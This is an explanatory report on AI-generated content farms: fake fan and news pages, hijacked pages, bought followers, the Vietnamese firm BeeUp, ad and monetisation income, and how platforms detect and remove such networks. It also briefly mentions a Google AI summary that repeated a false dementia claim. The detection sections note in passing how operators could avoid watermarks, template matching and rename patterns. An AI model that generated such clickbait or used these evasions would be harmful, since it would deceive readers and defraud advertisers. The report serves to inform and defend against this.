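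Fabricated bad news about a celebrity can also be flattering, giving fans reason to worry about and admire the person in the same post. In June and July 2025, a page called Country Roots Revival falsely reported three times that Micky Dolenz, the last surviving member of the Monkees, was in hospital. In the third story, he had been visiting flood victims in Texas. Duke, the editor of Lead Stories, happened to be sitting near Dolenz in a California restaurant at the time and found him in good health. Dolenz posted a video telling fans that he was fine, but that October an associated page claimed he had been in a car crash and that his first words to the rescuers were, "Is everyone else okay?"

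*Lies for Clicks* (Starbird, 2026) examines a basketball page called Blue Lightning Hoops, which had 12,000 followers. Its logo named one women's team, the Chicago Sky, while its description promised news about Angel Reese, a star who had moved from the Sky to the Atlanta Dream. When the Dream reached the league's finals in October 2026, the page announced that one of the team's former coaches had dementia. Starbird could find no evidence of this. The post quoted the coach's sister as blaming injuries from playing football, although the coach was a woman in her eighties who had presumably never played it professionally. The post also said she had played for the Dream, which she had only coached.

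This post was sad rather than flattering, but it shows how a fake fan page can follow public attention from a player to her new team and then to the team's old coach. It appeared in Starbird's feed even though it had only 25 reactions, one comment and three shares when Starbird captured it. Starbird's research team had been studying posts about the league for months, which may have made Facebook more likely to show it. A post probably doesn't need to be popular to reach a user whose interests it closely matches. Readers could also find the story through Google, where a search for the coach's name and "dementia" produced an AI summary that repeated the claim and linked to the post.

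Once a page has fans' attention, it can post almost anything about the person they like. Lead Stories (2026) describes a page called "The Streisand Legacy", which posted in April 2026 that Barbra Streisand would be a headliner at the football World Cup. The next month, it posted a story in which she complained that pro-Israel billionaires were undermining her. Both stories could appeal to people who think Streisand deserves better.

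Sports teams offer even more material because there is something new to say about them every week. Alethea, a disinformation-detection company, found that supposed fan pages for teams published fake AI content more than 50 times a day (Front Office Sports, 2026). That is over four times the average for the pages in Lavigne and colleagues' network on its busiest day. Alethea also found that pages about American football typically had managers in India and Vietnam, but most listed the address and phone number of a small local business, which might have reassured a suspicious fan who checked only the contact details.

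### Adverts, stolen pages and bought followers

Operators who don't want to wait for a page to be recommended can advertise it. Many of the British pages' adverts had a button for Farage's supporters to press. Anyone who pressed it was probably a real person who liked him, and so was likely to react to the next story about his kindness. Buying a small number of keen followers may be a cheap way to get the early reactions that lead to recommendations. That would explain why the adverts Full Fact saw didn't contain the invented stories, though the operators have never confirmed that this was their aim.

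Operators can also take over someone else's page. Of the 125 pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample, 50 had changed their names, often from one about an entirely different subject. A name change alone doesn't prove theft, since an owner can sell a page or change its topic, but in several cases there was other evidence that the page had been stolen. "Life Nature" began in 2011 as the page of a touring band called Rock the Nation USA. It had about 9,400 followers when its name changed on 29 December 2023 and it started posting AI-generated images. Between 31 December and 6 January it gained 328,900 more. The band's booking agent told the technology site 404 Media that somebody had hacked the page.

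Some of the pages' follower growth may have been fake. Some renamed pages gained huge numbers of followers before they had posted anything that could explain it, and DiResta and Goldstein give Life Nature as an example. That page's second post after its name change received more than 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments, or about one comment for every two likes, while the crab Jesus image had about one for every 50 reactions. The difference could have come from fake accounts or from a caption that begged for comments.

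Other pages in the sample had once belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a high school band in North Carolina. 404 Media also reported that hackers had stolen a real dog rescue's page and turned it into an AI content farm.

Scammers steal pages for similar reasons. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* covers 232 pages that spent over $13 million on fraudulent adverts. Several of the pages had been stolen from public figures, such as a Fox News meteorologist. They advertised false government benefits rather than heart-warming stories, but they show how a thief can use a familiar name to make an advert look trustworthy.

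Operators can also buy accounts instead of stealing them, and sellers advertise openly on Telegram, according to Graphika's *PuppetMaster*. The followers that come with a purchased account may be fake. Meta removed more than 8,600 accounts, pages and groups belonging to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation (Michigan Public, 2023). Together they had about 561,000 followers, but Meta said many of these were fake, because the operators appeared to have bought pages from spammers in Vietnam and Bangladesh. A content farm that bought from the same suppliers would also get many fake followers.

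### Why follower counts mislead

A large follower count can be misleading even when the followers are real. A page that changes hands keeps followers who joined for something else. The 9,400 followers of Rock the Nation USA, for example, presumably joined for concert dates. Followers may also see very little of what a page publishes, because its posts compete with everything else in their feeds. Even if all 25 reactions to the story about the basketball coach came from followers of Blue Lightning Hoops, that is only one reaction for every 480 followers.

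Follower counts become a less reliable measure of audience when they are added across pages. DFRLab's *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026) describes 45 pages aimed at Romanian speakers. The pages used nostalgia and lifestyle posts to attract engagement, and sensational news to send readers to outside websites. Together they had more than 17.5 million followers, while Romania has about 19 million people. Some of the followers may live in Moldova or elsewhere abroad, but many must be fake or follow more than one of the pages, so the total can't be the number of people the network reached.

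The median page had 81,000 followers in DiResta and Goldstein's sample and 11,000 in the network described by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), but this doesn't show that farms' audiences have shrunk, because the researchers chose pages differently. DiResta and Goldstein looked for pages that had posted many AI images, partly by checking which ones Facebook recommended, so they were likely to find successful ones. Lavigne and colleagues, who carried out the later study, tried to map a whole network, including pages that might have been only a few weeks old.

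A follower count can also understate a page's reach, because a recommended post can travel far beyond the page's followers. *Celebrity slop* (Silverman, 2025) describes a silent still-image video that repeated a false rumour about Vanessa Bryant, the widow of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. It received more than 36 million views in four days, although the hundreds of pages in the wider network had only tens of millions of followers between them. However, Meta says in the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report* that it can count a view of a video even if the user didn't watch it. If the counter on the post worked the same way, many of the 36 million views may have come from users who scrolled past.

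## Who pays for the posts

A page's owner earns money from views only if somebody pays for the attention. This was true even of the silent video about Vanessa Bryant, which had 36 million views. The likely payers are advertisers and platforms. Advertisers pay for space on websites, and a page can send its readers to those sites through links in the comments. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube pay some account owners directly through monetisation programmes.

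| | Adverts on an outside website | Monetisation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Advertisers, often without knowing where their adverts appear | The platform, mostly from its own advertising income |
| What triggers payment | An advert loads, or a visitor clicks on it | Views or engagement that the platform counts as eligible |
| Who takes a share | The companies that buy, auction and sell the space | The platform |
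| What the owner needs | A website that an advertising service accepts | An account that the platform admits |

An owner can use both routes. Full Fact found evidence of the first on the British pages but could not establish whether Meta was also paying.

### Adverts on outside websites

Silverman, who investigated American hoax pages for Indicator and also drew on research by the disinformation expert Marc Owen Jones, thought the pages' aim was to turn engagement into clicks on affiliated websites. The page with the Vanessa Bryant video, for example, had put a link to a related article in the comments. When the television network CBS announced that it was cancelling Stephen Colbert's show, dozens of pages began inventing new jobs for him, including a programme with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic member of Congress.

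Suppose a reader follows a link like that to a longer version of the story about the 47 dogs. As the website loads, it sends a request to an advertising exchange, an automated marketplace for advertising space. The request includes the site's address and some information about the reader, such as their country and type of device. Software acting for advertisers bids for the space, and the winner's advert appears, usually in less than a second. Most advertisers pay when the advert loads, but some pay only if the reader clicks it.

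The companies between the advertiser and the website each keep a share. In 2023, Google said that a website using its AdSense service would keep about 68% of what an advertiser spent through Google Ads. Other chains of companies take different amounts.

Advertisers in these auctions often pay to reach a type of reader and may never look at the list of sites where their ads appear. A Canadian company that wants to reach Canadians can easily end up funding a fake Canadian news site. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that Canadian advertisers were unwittingly funding the network of 340 pages.

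Websites linked from Facebook can also draw visitors from search engines. AFP investigated Vietnamese-run pages that linked to websites full of AI-generated articles and adverts about Australian politics. Giano Libot, an analyst who works with public online data, told the agency that the material was "designed for the algorithm in search engines to pick up". A story that fails on Facebook might still earn a little from people who find it through Google. Duke similarly argues that thousands of AI-generated articles can bring in significant advertising income even if none goes viral.

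Some of these businesses may not need a Facebook page. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a group that left its instructions to the AI visible in its websites' code. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, the group used a language model and an image generator to produce emotionally manipulative clickbait for sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs. DoubleVerify, which discovered the network, named it AutoBait and counted tens of millions of ad impressions.

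DoubleVerify sells advertisers protection from sites like these, so it has a commercial reason to make the problem sound serious. According to PPC Land's headline, the network cost advertisers millions, presumably of dollars. With fewer than 100 million displays, even $2 million would be more than $20 per thousand displays, which seems high for a clickbait blog. The count may cover only part of the network's life, but the cost could also be much lower than the headline figure.

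### BeeUp

The fullest account of a company in this business is a joint investigation published in November 2026 by Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster VRT, the Dutch broadcaster KRO-NCRV's investigative programme Pointer, Leiden University's fact-checking project Nieuwscheckers, and Lead Stories.

The investigators found 756 Dutch-language pages that people in Vietnam were secretly running. Vermanen and colleagues, who reported Pointer's part of the story, attribute at least half of the pages to BeeUp, a company in Hanoi. BeeUp's posts make a sensational claim, sometimes with an AI-generated picture, and the first comments link to the full article on one of dozens of Vietnamese-run news sites, each with several adverts. The company also uses fake followers to make its pages look credible. They are unlikely to visit the websites, so they earn it nothing directly, but they may reassure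 real readers who do.

The worst posts were death hoaxes. The pages falsely reported the deaths of at least 70 well-known Dutch people and 20 well-known Flemish people, including King Willem-Alexander, the football coach Louis van Gaal and the cyclist Eddy Merckx. At least half of these hoaxes also came from BeeUp.

A business that needs clicks has a reason to invent deaths, because somebody who reads that a favourite singer has died will want to know how, and has to open the link to find out. The caption about Farage and the dogs, by contrast, tells almost the whole story on Facebook. A flattering story may therefore be better for collecting likes than for sending people to a website, unless the operator leaves out the ending.

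BeeUp's chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, had ignored questions from journalists in several countries. Pointer reached him through Vo Kieu "Bao" Uyen, a Vietnamese journalist, and Lead Stories calls his decision to speak on camera a world first. Ngo said that his staff of about 25 concentrated on Europe because other countries brought in too little money. He acknowledged that employees published fake news but said nobody checked the posts.

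The volume of posts suggests that checking was never a realistic part of the job, although this answer makes the falsehoods sound like a failure of supervision. If BeeUp's half of the pages produced half of the posts, it published about 640 a day in Dutch alone, or roughly 25 per employee. Each employee covers three or four countries, so if every country got that many posts, an employee would have to publish one every five or six minutes in an eight-hour day. Both assumptions could be wrong, but an employee working at anything like that speed would not have time to check facts such as whether a Flemish television chef was still alive.

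BeeUp had also made flattering stories, and journalists had known about the company for more than a year. *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'* (Phương Linh, 2026), an article for a Vietnamese business website, retells the investigation by Källkritikbyrån, a Swedish fact-checking organisation. The investigation began with a Facebook picture of Inês, a fictional nurse with red eyes who had supposedly cried in private after an exhausting shift with two dying patients. The post drew more than 65,000 interactions, including over 13,000 comments, according to Phương Linh's *Một bức ảnh AI khiến 65.000 người Thụy Điển mắc lừa* (2026).

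The story came from "Sverige Direkt", a page that appeared in mid-July 2025 and also praised firefighters, refuse workers and military families. The page listed an American phone number, but its email address used a Vietnamese domain. Källkritikbyrån searched for other pages with the same domain and found several that had started at about the same time, with names such as "Dagens Sverige" ("Today's Sweden"). Its search eventually led to BeeUp and to "Hupchao", Ngo's nickname.

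According to the headline of Phương Linh's article, the company has 1,700 pages and 10 million followers. If the page count is right, each employee looks after an average of 68 pages. The follower count probably includes many fake followers. More than a year after the Swedish findings, the company was still operating, with at least 378 pages in Dutch.

### Political posts without a political client

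Politics was a fairly small part of the Dutch-language business. De Kanttekening's *Vietnamese bedrijven overspoelen Facebook met radicaal-rechts nepnieuws over Nederland* (2026) reports that the pages had published more than 40,000 misleading or invented posts about Dutch politics since late 2025. These made up about 4% of all the pages' posts over two years, although the share in the final year must have been higher. The political posts portrayed right-wing politicians such as Geert Wilders, Lidewij de Vos and Mona Keijzer favourably and often targeted left-wing politicians and migrants.

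Nieuwscheckers and its partners concluded that the motive behind the Dutch posts was mainly money, although the posts look very much like the work of somebody who wants the Dutch right to win elections. On the British pages, praise for politicians from competing parties was a good clue that the operator was chasing clicks. That clue is weaker in the Dutch case because the posts consistently favour one side. The wider output still supports a financial motive, because a political client would have little use for hundreds of thousands of posts about soap operas and dead cyclists.

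If posts that praise Wilders do better than posts that praise his opponents, a farm that copies its successful posts can also end up favoring him, even if its owners have no political opinions. Ngo's interview supports the commercial explanation for BeeUp's pages, but it can't show why the owners of the other pages published what they did.

Reports differ slightly on where the money came from. De Kanttekening refers to adverts on Facebook, while Vermanen and colleagues describe adverts on the websites the posts linked to. The second account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and comes directly from the investigators. Neither account rules out that Meta also paid some of the pages.

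In 2026, DFRLab described a Romanian-language network that is harder to classify because it sent its readers to fringe news outlets. If such an outlet carries adverts, each visitor can bring in a little money and also read its political content. The owner might care about only one of these, or might use the advertising to pay for the politics. The advertiser pays in either case, and could be funding a cause it opposes.

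### Payments from Facebook and YouTube

A page that belongs to a monetisation programme can earn money without sending its readers anywhere. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Koebler (2024) found that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-generated pictures. Many had learned how to do this from YouTube videos or from guides sold on Telegram.

One teacher, Gyan Abhishek, used a giant touch screen to analyse successful pages, speaking in Hindi. One of his examples had 112,000 followers and posted images of starving children and emaciated old men. He said that Indians were very emotional and told viewers they should make a similar page. Another, "Dream Home", had 113,000 followers and showed houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. He pointed out that its audience was mainly American, so it earned more from fewer views.

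Abhishek said Facebook's performance bonus paid $100 for every 1,000 likes. He estimated that one picture with 700 likes "must have earned $100", but at his own rate it would have earned $70. People who teach others how to get rich often exaggerate, so his rate and his estimate may both be too high.

His rate looks generous when applied to better-documented posts. The story about the 47 dogs would have earned $4,000 from its 40,000 reactions, and all of the flattering posts that Full Fact recorded about $38,000. The AI-generated kitchen picture, with its 1.9 million interactions, would have made $190,000, or $4.75 for every 1,000 views. If Facebook had routinely paid that much for a picture, hardly anybody would have needed a website. A few people may have received the bonus at such a rate for a short time, but it probably wasn't typical.

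The performance bonus is no longer a separate scheme. In October 2024, Meta began merging it with two schemes for sharing advertising income to form Facebook Content Monetization, which pays for videos, photos and text posts according to their performance. Meta doesn't publish a standard rate, so outsiders can't work out a page's earnings from its views.

This kind of programme may suit flattering stories better than the website route, because it can reward a post that satisfies readers without sending them to another site. If so, how a farm gets paid could influence how much praise it publishes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

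YouTube's programme is easier to follow because its terms are public. Creators who qualify get 55% of the advertising income from ordinary videos and 45% of the income allocated to them from Shorts, its short vertical videos. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels with AI-generated presenters, scripts written by language models and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, one channel falsely claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

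At an assumed rate of $1 per 1,000 views, those channels' two billion views would have earned $2 million, though some channels or videos may have earned nothing. Thomas, in *Hoe een Nederlands netwerk anoniem rijk wordt met AI-video's vol misleiding*, describes a similar case on a smaller scale, in which an anonymous Dutch network earned hundreds of thousands of euros from misleading AI videos on YouTube.

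### What a farm might earn

No farm has published its accounts, but a worked example can show which numbers matter most. The imaginary farm in this example earns all its money from adverts on its websites.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 600 | Invented |
| Posts per page each month | 50 | Close to the average for the Dutch-language pages |
| Average views per post | 5,000 | A guess based on 267 interactions per post in the 340-page network and the kitchen picture's 21 views per interaction |
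| Viewers who open the link | 1% | A guess |
| Income per 1,000 website visits, after fees | $10 | A guess |
| Cost of generating a post | 3 cents | GPT-4's price in 2023, without a picture |
| Wages | $4,800 a month | Ten people working 160 hours each at $3 an hour |
| Pages removed each month | 10% | A guess |
| Cost of replacing a page | $50 | A guess that includes adverts and income lost while the new page grows |

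The farm publishes 30,000 posts a month, which get 150 million views. One per cent of the viewers open the link, making 1.5 million visits. The farm earns $15,000 from these visits, or 10 cents for every 1,000 views on Facebook.

Generating the posts costs $900, wages cost $4,800, and replacing 60 pages costs $3,000. The total is $8,700, which leaves a profit of $6,300. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

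| Change | Monthly profit or loss |
|---|---|
| None | $6,300 profit |
| Meta's programme pays another 10 cents per 1,000 views | $21,300 profit |
| Website visits earn half as much | $1,200 loss |
| Posts average 820 views | $6,240 loss |
| Somebody reviews every post, raising its cost to 37 cents | $3,900 loss |
| Meta removes 1% of the pages each month | $9,000 profit |
| Meta removes 31% of the pages each month | $0 |
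| Meta removes 50% of the pages each month | $5,700 loss |

The farm breaks even at about 2,900 views per post. At 10 cents per 1,000 views, a video with 36 million views would bring in $3,600, almost a quarter of the farm's monthly income.

The Dutch-language pages would get 820 views if every 21 views produced one reaction or comment. BeeUp has stayed in business with such pages, so at least one of the guesses is probably too pessimistic for it. The Dutch pages might get more views per reaction, or their visitors might be worth more than a cent each. The table shows that a fairly small difference in advertising income could decide whether a farm is profitable, but it can't show that any real farm is.

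Removing pages hurts the farm only when it happens often. At the break-even rate of 31%, Meta would have to delete 186 of the 600 pages every month. Removals after press inquiries were much smaller. In March 2026, for example, Meta took down 13 pages after AFP asked about them. A farm could treat losses on that scale as an ordinary business expense. But if Meta deleted all the linked pages together, the farm would have nowhere left to post.

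### What the platforms gain and lose

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising, so it benefits when people spend longer on Facebook. Someone who stops to read about a kind politician, comments on the story and comes back to see the replies will probably see more adverts. The farms also buy adverts from Meta, though the British pages' small campaigns can't matter much to a company of its size.

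When a reader leaves Facebook for a farm's website, Facebook loses their attention and the website gets the advertising money. If the page belongs to the monetisation programme, the reader stays on Facebook, but Meta has to pay the page's owner. In principle, this gives Meta a direct financial reason to keep fabricated stories out of the programme. It has less reason to object to a popular page that keeps people on Facebook without asking for payment.

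Meta can lose money by leaving such pages alone. Users may get tired of AI-generated pictures and spend less time on the site, and advertisers may complain if their products appear next to a fake death notice. Regulators can cost Meta much more than either group. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. None of this makes a farm's posts clearly illegal, but these pressures give Meta a reason to show that it is doing something.

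Critics say that Meta made the problem worse in early 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Duke writes that the stories have spread at "epidemic-level speed" since then, and Silverman's headline also links the hoax pages to relaxed moderation. Duke is not neutral, because Lead Stories, his organisation, was one of the fact-checkers that lost its work for Meta. The timing alone doesn't show that Meta's decision caused the spread, since AI tools were improving and getting cheaper during the same months. The flattering posts also flourished in Britain, where Meta still pays Full Fact to check them, so the end of the American programme can't be the whole explanation, though it may have helped the farms.

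Meta and YouTube tightened or clarified their payment rules in 2025. In April, Meta said networks using hundreds of accounts to share the same spam would be ineligible for monetisation and might reach fewer people. In July, it added penalties for accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photographs or text. These accounts would temporarily lose access to the monetisation programme, and Facebook would show all their posts to fewer people.

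The July rule fits fabricated good news poorly, because a farm that invents a story about Farage and generates a new picture hasn't copied anybody. The April rule is more useful because it targets networks, and farms often repeat one template across many pages. A careful operator could still change the names and pictures until the posts no longer looked the same.

YouTube's rule describes the business more closely. In July 2025 the company renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and made clear that mass-produced videos could not earn money. YouTube called this a minor update and said such material had been ineligible for years. If so, the change gave the company little new power, and how well it had been enforcing the rule matters more.

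The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Meta said that in the first half of 2025 it had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large content producers, and had acted against 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. It is unclear from these figures how many of the accounts published invented stories or had been receiving money. On YouTube, the network that DFRLab described had nearly two billion views by March 2026, eight months after the update. Some of those views may predate the update, and YouTube may have refused to pay for others.

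Even if these rules were perfectly enforced, a page that Meta expels from its monetisation programme could still earn money through websites by posting links in the comments for as long as it stays online. Advertising companies are in a better position to stop this. Vermanen and colleagues found 756 pages but only dozens of websites behind them, so refusing to sell adverts on one site could cut the income of many pages at once. The advertising companies would, however, lose their own share of that income.

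## How the posts are detected and removed

People can detect a farm from its pages' pictures, captions and behaviour. Pictures get most of the public attention, but behaviour is usually better evidence and matters more under Meta's rules. Once someone notices the farm, Meta can delete its pages and advertising companies can drop its website.

### Marks in the file

A provenance mark is a visible or hidden signal in a file showing that AI made it. Some of the pictures that Full Fact examined, including the one of Nigel Farage with the dog, had the visible watermark of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Some contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. Either mark is almost conclusive evidence that AI was involved, but a picture with neither may still be AI-generated, because the operator may have used another company's generator.

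The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard meant to work across companies that stores a record of a file's origin and edits in its metadata. The record travels with the file but isn't visible in the picture. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, says in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that platforms can read this record easily but users can also easily remove it. Some AI tools don't attach the metadata at all.

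Two audits suggest that platforms fail to label much AI content even in ordinary use. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (about 33%). For the second audit, published by Indicator on 18 March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

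Platforms fail to label some AI-generated content partly because companies mark their files differently. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised everything from OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But Instagram labelled some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to pictures from meta.ai, even though it sits on the group's steering committee.

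Neither audit included Facebook, where most of the known flattering stories appeared. Instagram did poorly, and Facebook might too because it has the same owner, although the two apps may handle files differently. A farm can also choose a generator that adds no marks, so even the best platform would probably label less than 67% of a careful farm's pictures.

The platforms' own totals are little help in estimating what share of AI-generated posts they label. TikTok has labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*, but that could be most of its AI videos or a small fraction of them. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* gives totals for its "AI info" label, but counts a labelled post only if there was "user label activity" on it.

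Meta adds that label automatically only to still images. For video and audio, it relies on uploaders to disclose that they used AI. Meta's *Misinformation* policy requires this disclosure for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but doesn't mention still images. Whoever posted the picture of Farage and the dog therefore didn't have to disclose anything under that rule. A farm that posted the same picture as a silent video presumably would have to, but seems unlikely to comply.

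### Mistakes and classifiers

When a post carries no mark showing that it was AI-generated, investigators have to rely on mistakes. The woman beside Farage in the dog picture doesn't look like his partner. Some captions about Britain mentioned "federal funding" or donations in dollars, probably because someone had adapted an American story. These mistakes expose careless operators, but a farm could avoid many of them by adding a line to its instructions to the model.

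Platforms also use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate how likely it is that a picture is AI-made or a post is false. In January 2025, Indicator reported that detectors of AI images had failed a basic test. They have probably improved since, and Meta and TikTok were among the companies that had recently introduced new detectors, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026).

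Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it checks millions of pictures. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of a million pictures are AI-made, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the real photographs. It will flag 47,500 AI pictures and 9,500 real ones, so one flag in six will be wrong. Most of the correct flags wouldn't help find content farms either, since people also use AI for birthday cards and jokes.

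These posts are harder to detect with text classifiers, because a caption about a politician buying a dog shelter reads much the same whether or not it is true. Matching famous faces works better, at least for scams. Meta says its detection systems helped cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Scammers responded by posing as local doctors, soldiers and aid workers, who are harder for victims to check. Content farms already praise invented soldiers and nurses, who are similarly hard to check.

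Platforms can't rely on reader reports alone to find these posts. In the gift-card scam that used AI pictures as bait, Meta found that people often took the posts for ordinary junk and may never have reported them. Someone who believes a story about rescued dogs has even less reason to report it.

### What connects the pages

A network is easier to recognise than a single post. *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* (Reinwald, 2026), an article for the Australian news agency AAP, examined Facebook pages called The Australian, Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin. The Bulletin had posted hundreds of times in a few weeks. In one story, Senator Pauline Hanson accused a fellow senator, Fatima Payman, of corruption and demanded that she repay $75 million. In another, a politician introduced a bill to keep overseas-born Australians out of certain parliamentary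 positions. Parliament's transcripts contained no record of either event. The page called The Australian falsely reported that Hanson had collapsed in parliament, and so many worried people contacted her that she issued a statement.

The pictures had flaws, such as Australian flags with misplaced stars, but the connections between the pages were more revealing. Australia Times posted almost the same content as the Bulletin, and all three pages used their comments to send readers to the same website, which was full of adverts and more false stories. Experts told AAP that the pages appeared to be a coordinated attempt to make money from web traffic.

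Repeated text is the easiest connection between pages to find, since anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine. Meta says it reduces the distribution of posts when seemingly independent pages post the same content at high rates. This should catch pages that copy one another word for word, but it may miss stories that a language model has varied from a template. Honest publishers also run identical text, such as when local newspapers print the same agency report.

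Pages that change at the same time are more suspicious. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed a Russian network of four pages and six accounts that posed as local media. The operators had created some of the pages months earlier and filled them with legitimate news, then renamed them all at once just before the campaign. More patient operators could avoid this pattern by spreading the changes over several months or buying pages with unrelated histories.

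Accounts that have hardly posted are harder to detect from their behaviour. Meta disabled more than 575,000 such Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that it thinks were being stored for later use in scams. It identified them from registration signals and their supposedly Hindi names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants.

The main reason to doubt that the pages praising Farage were British was the location of their managers. A foreign manager is only a reason to look further, since many honest businesses employ people abroad. Managers who appear to be local may also be concealing where they are. The operators of the Hungarian pages used proxy servers to hide their location. In the gift-card scam, the accounts seemed to come from many countries, although Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria.

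A shared website is probably the best evidence available to outsiders that pages with different names, managers and stories are connected. It also shows where some of the money comes from. It doesn't help with pages that earn money only from Meta's monetisation programme, and an operator can hide the connection between groups of pages by registering a separate web address for each group.

Meta's August 2026 report supports the view that behaviour matters more than pictures for detection. Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some way, but Meta found them through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis. These findings don't show how many networks Meta missed.

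### Which rule does a kind story break?

Farms can survive long after someone recognises a story as false, because Meta doesn't generally ban falsehoods. The table applies Meta's main rules to the story about the 47 dogs, drawing on the company's *Spam* policy and its policies on inauthentic behaviour and misinformation.

| Rule | What it forbids | Does the dog story break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful misinformation | Falsehoods likely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, some false health claims, and interference with voting or a census | No |
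| Spam | Posting at very high frequency, buying or selling pages, paying for engagement, misleading links | The story doesn't, but the page might |
| Impersonation | Misrepresenting an identity to mislead people or escape enforcement | Only if the operator poses as someone else |
| Inauthentic behaviour | Using inauthentic accounts or pages to deceive people about who is behind them or where they come from | Probably, if a foreign network poses as British |
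| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | A sophisticated version of the above, with false identities at its centre and active attempts to avoid detection | Possibly, depending on how the operators hide |

The last four rules depend on what the operator does, so they apply to flattering posts too. A flattering story, such as the one about Farage buying dog beds, doesn't break the misinformation rule because believing it won't hurt anyone or keep them from voting.

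The Oversight Board's case shows how narrow Meta's misinformation rule is. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* says the company left the video up because it wasn't likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with politics. The Board agreed that the rule didn't require removal, but said Meta should have added a label warning of a high risk of deception.

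If invented war damage doesn't break the rule, an invented dog rescue doesn't either. When the Board asked who was behind the page that posted the war video, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts that managed it: one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner already had a disabled account, and one for spam. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and the video.

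The three Australian pages might have fallen under similar rules. The false story about Payman is much nastier than the one about the dogs, but it doesn't clearly fit the misinformation rule either. Impersonation could also be an issue, because The Australian is the name of a real national newspaper. The repeated posts could count as spam, and a Vietnamese network posing as local media could count as inauthentic behaviour. Hundreds of posts in a few weeks would be weak evidence on their own, because real newspapers post that often.

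Meta cited both harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour when it removed the British pages, but did not specify which page broke which rule. Under its written policies, inauthentic behaviour is the more plausible ground.

An older version of that policy banned deceiving people about how popular a post was, or about who owned or controlled a page. Meta has deleted both clauses, which could help a farm. The remaining ban on deception about identity or origin probably covers a Vietnamese business that pretends to be British.

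The warning label that the Board wanted is of limited use against flattering stories. It is for realistic AI-generated or edited material that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter, and a story about a rescued dog may not qualify. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the label, and it doesn't reduce a post's distribution. Meta's payment rules may not help either. In April 2025 the company said it would stop paying accounts that use long, distracting captions unrelated to the content, Tubefilter (2025) reported, but the farms' long captions match their pictures.

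### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

Meta relies on other people to judge falsehoods that don't qualify for removal. Outside the United States, it still pays fact-checkers to do this. Its software sends them suspicious posts, and they can also choose posts themselves. When they rate a post "false" or "altered", Meta can label it and show it to fewer people, which hurts businesses that depend on recommendations.

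The weak point is fact-checkers' capacity, as the Board notes that Meta routinely flags more posts than they can handle. Meta's classifier sent them the Haifa video on the day it appeared, but nobody reviewed it. The news agency AFP had already debunked a very similar video, but Meta extends a rating only to identical or nearly identical copies, and the text added to the Facebook version may have been enough to prevent a match. Template stories can also escape matching, whether or not their makers know it, because a rating on a story about Farage in hospital would not extend to one about Rishi Sunak in hospital.

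Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end fact-checking in the United States and introduce Community Notes there, like those on X. When it launched the system, Meta said a note wouldn't reduce a post's distribution. Fewer readers may therefore believe a farm's story once it has a note, but the story may still reach as many people.

Notes also depend on volunteers, who have little reason to correct praise that looks harmless. In an opinion on the system, the Oversight Board concluded that its risks depend heavily on its design and the country where it is used, and that Meta would need to keep publishing data on how it works. Without such data, any estimate of how the switch affects flattering stories is a guess.

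### What takedown reports leave out

Meta still publishes threat reports, but less often. It announced a change of format after the quarterly report of May 2025. A report covering two quarters followed in December, according to Meta's list. The next came out on 11 March 2026, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirms, and the latest is dated August.

For each influence network, these reports usually list the number of accounts, pages and groups removed, their followers, and any money spent on adverts. The French and Spanish network that used patriotic adverts to attract followers had 38 accounts and pages, and spent around $21,400 on adverts. About 184,200 accounts followed its Facebook pages. The network behind the International Burke Institute, the fake Russian think tank, spent $6,400 on adverts, but its pages had only about 200 followers. That is about $32 a follower, though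 the adverts may also have reached people who didn't follow the pages.

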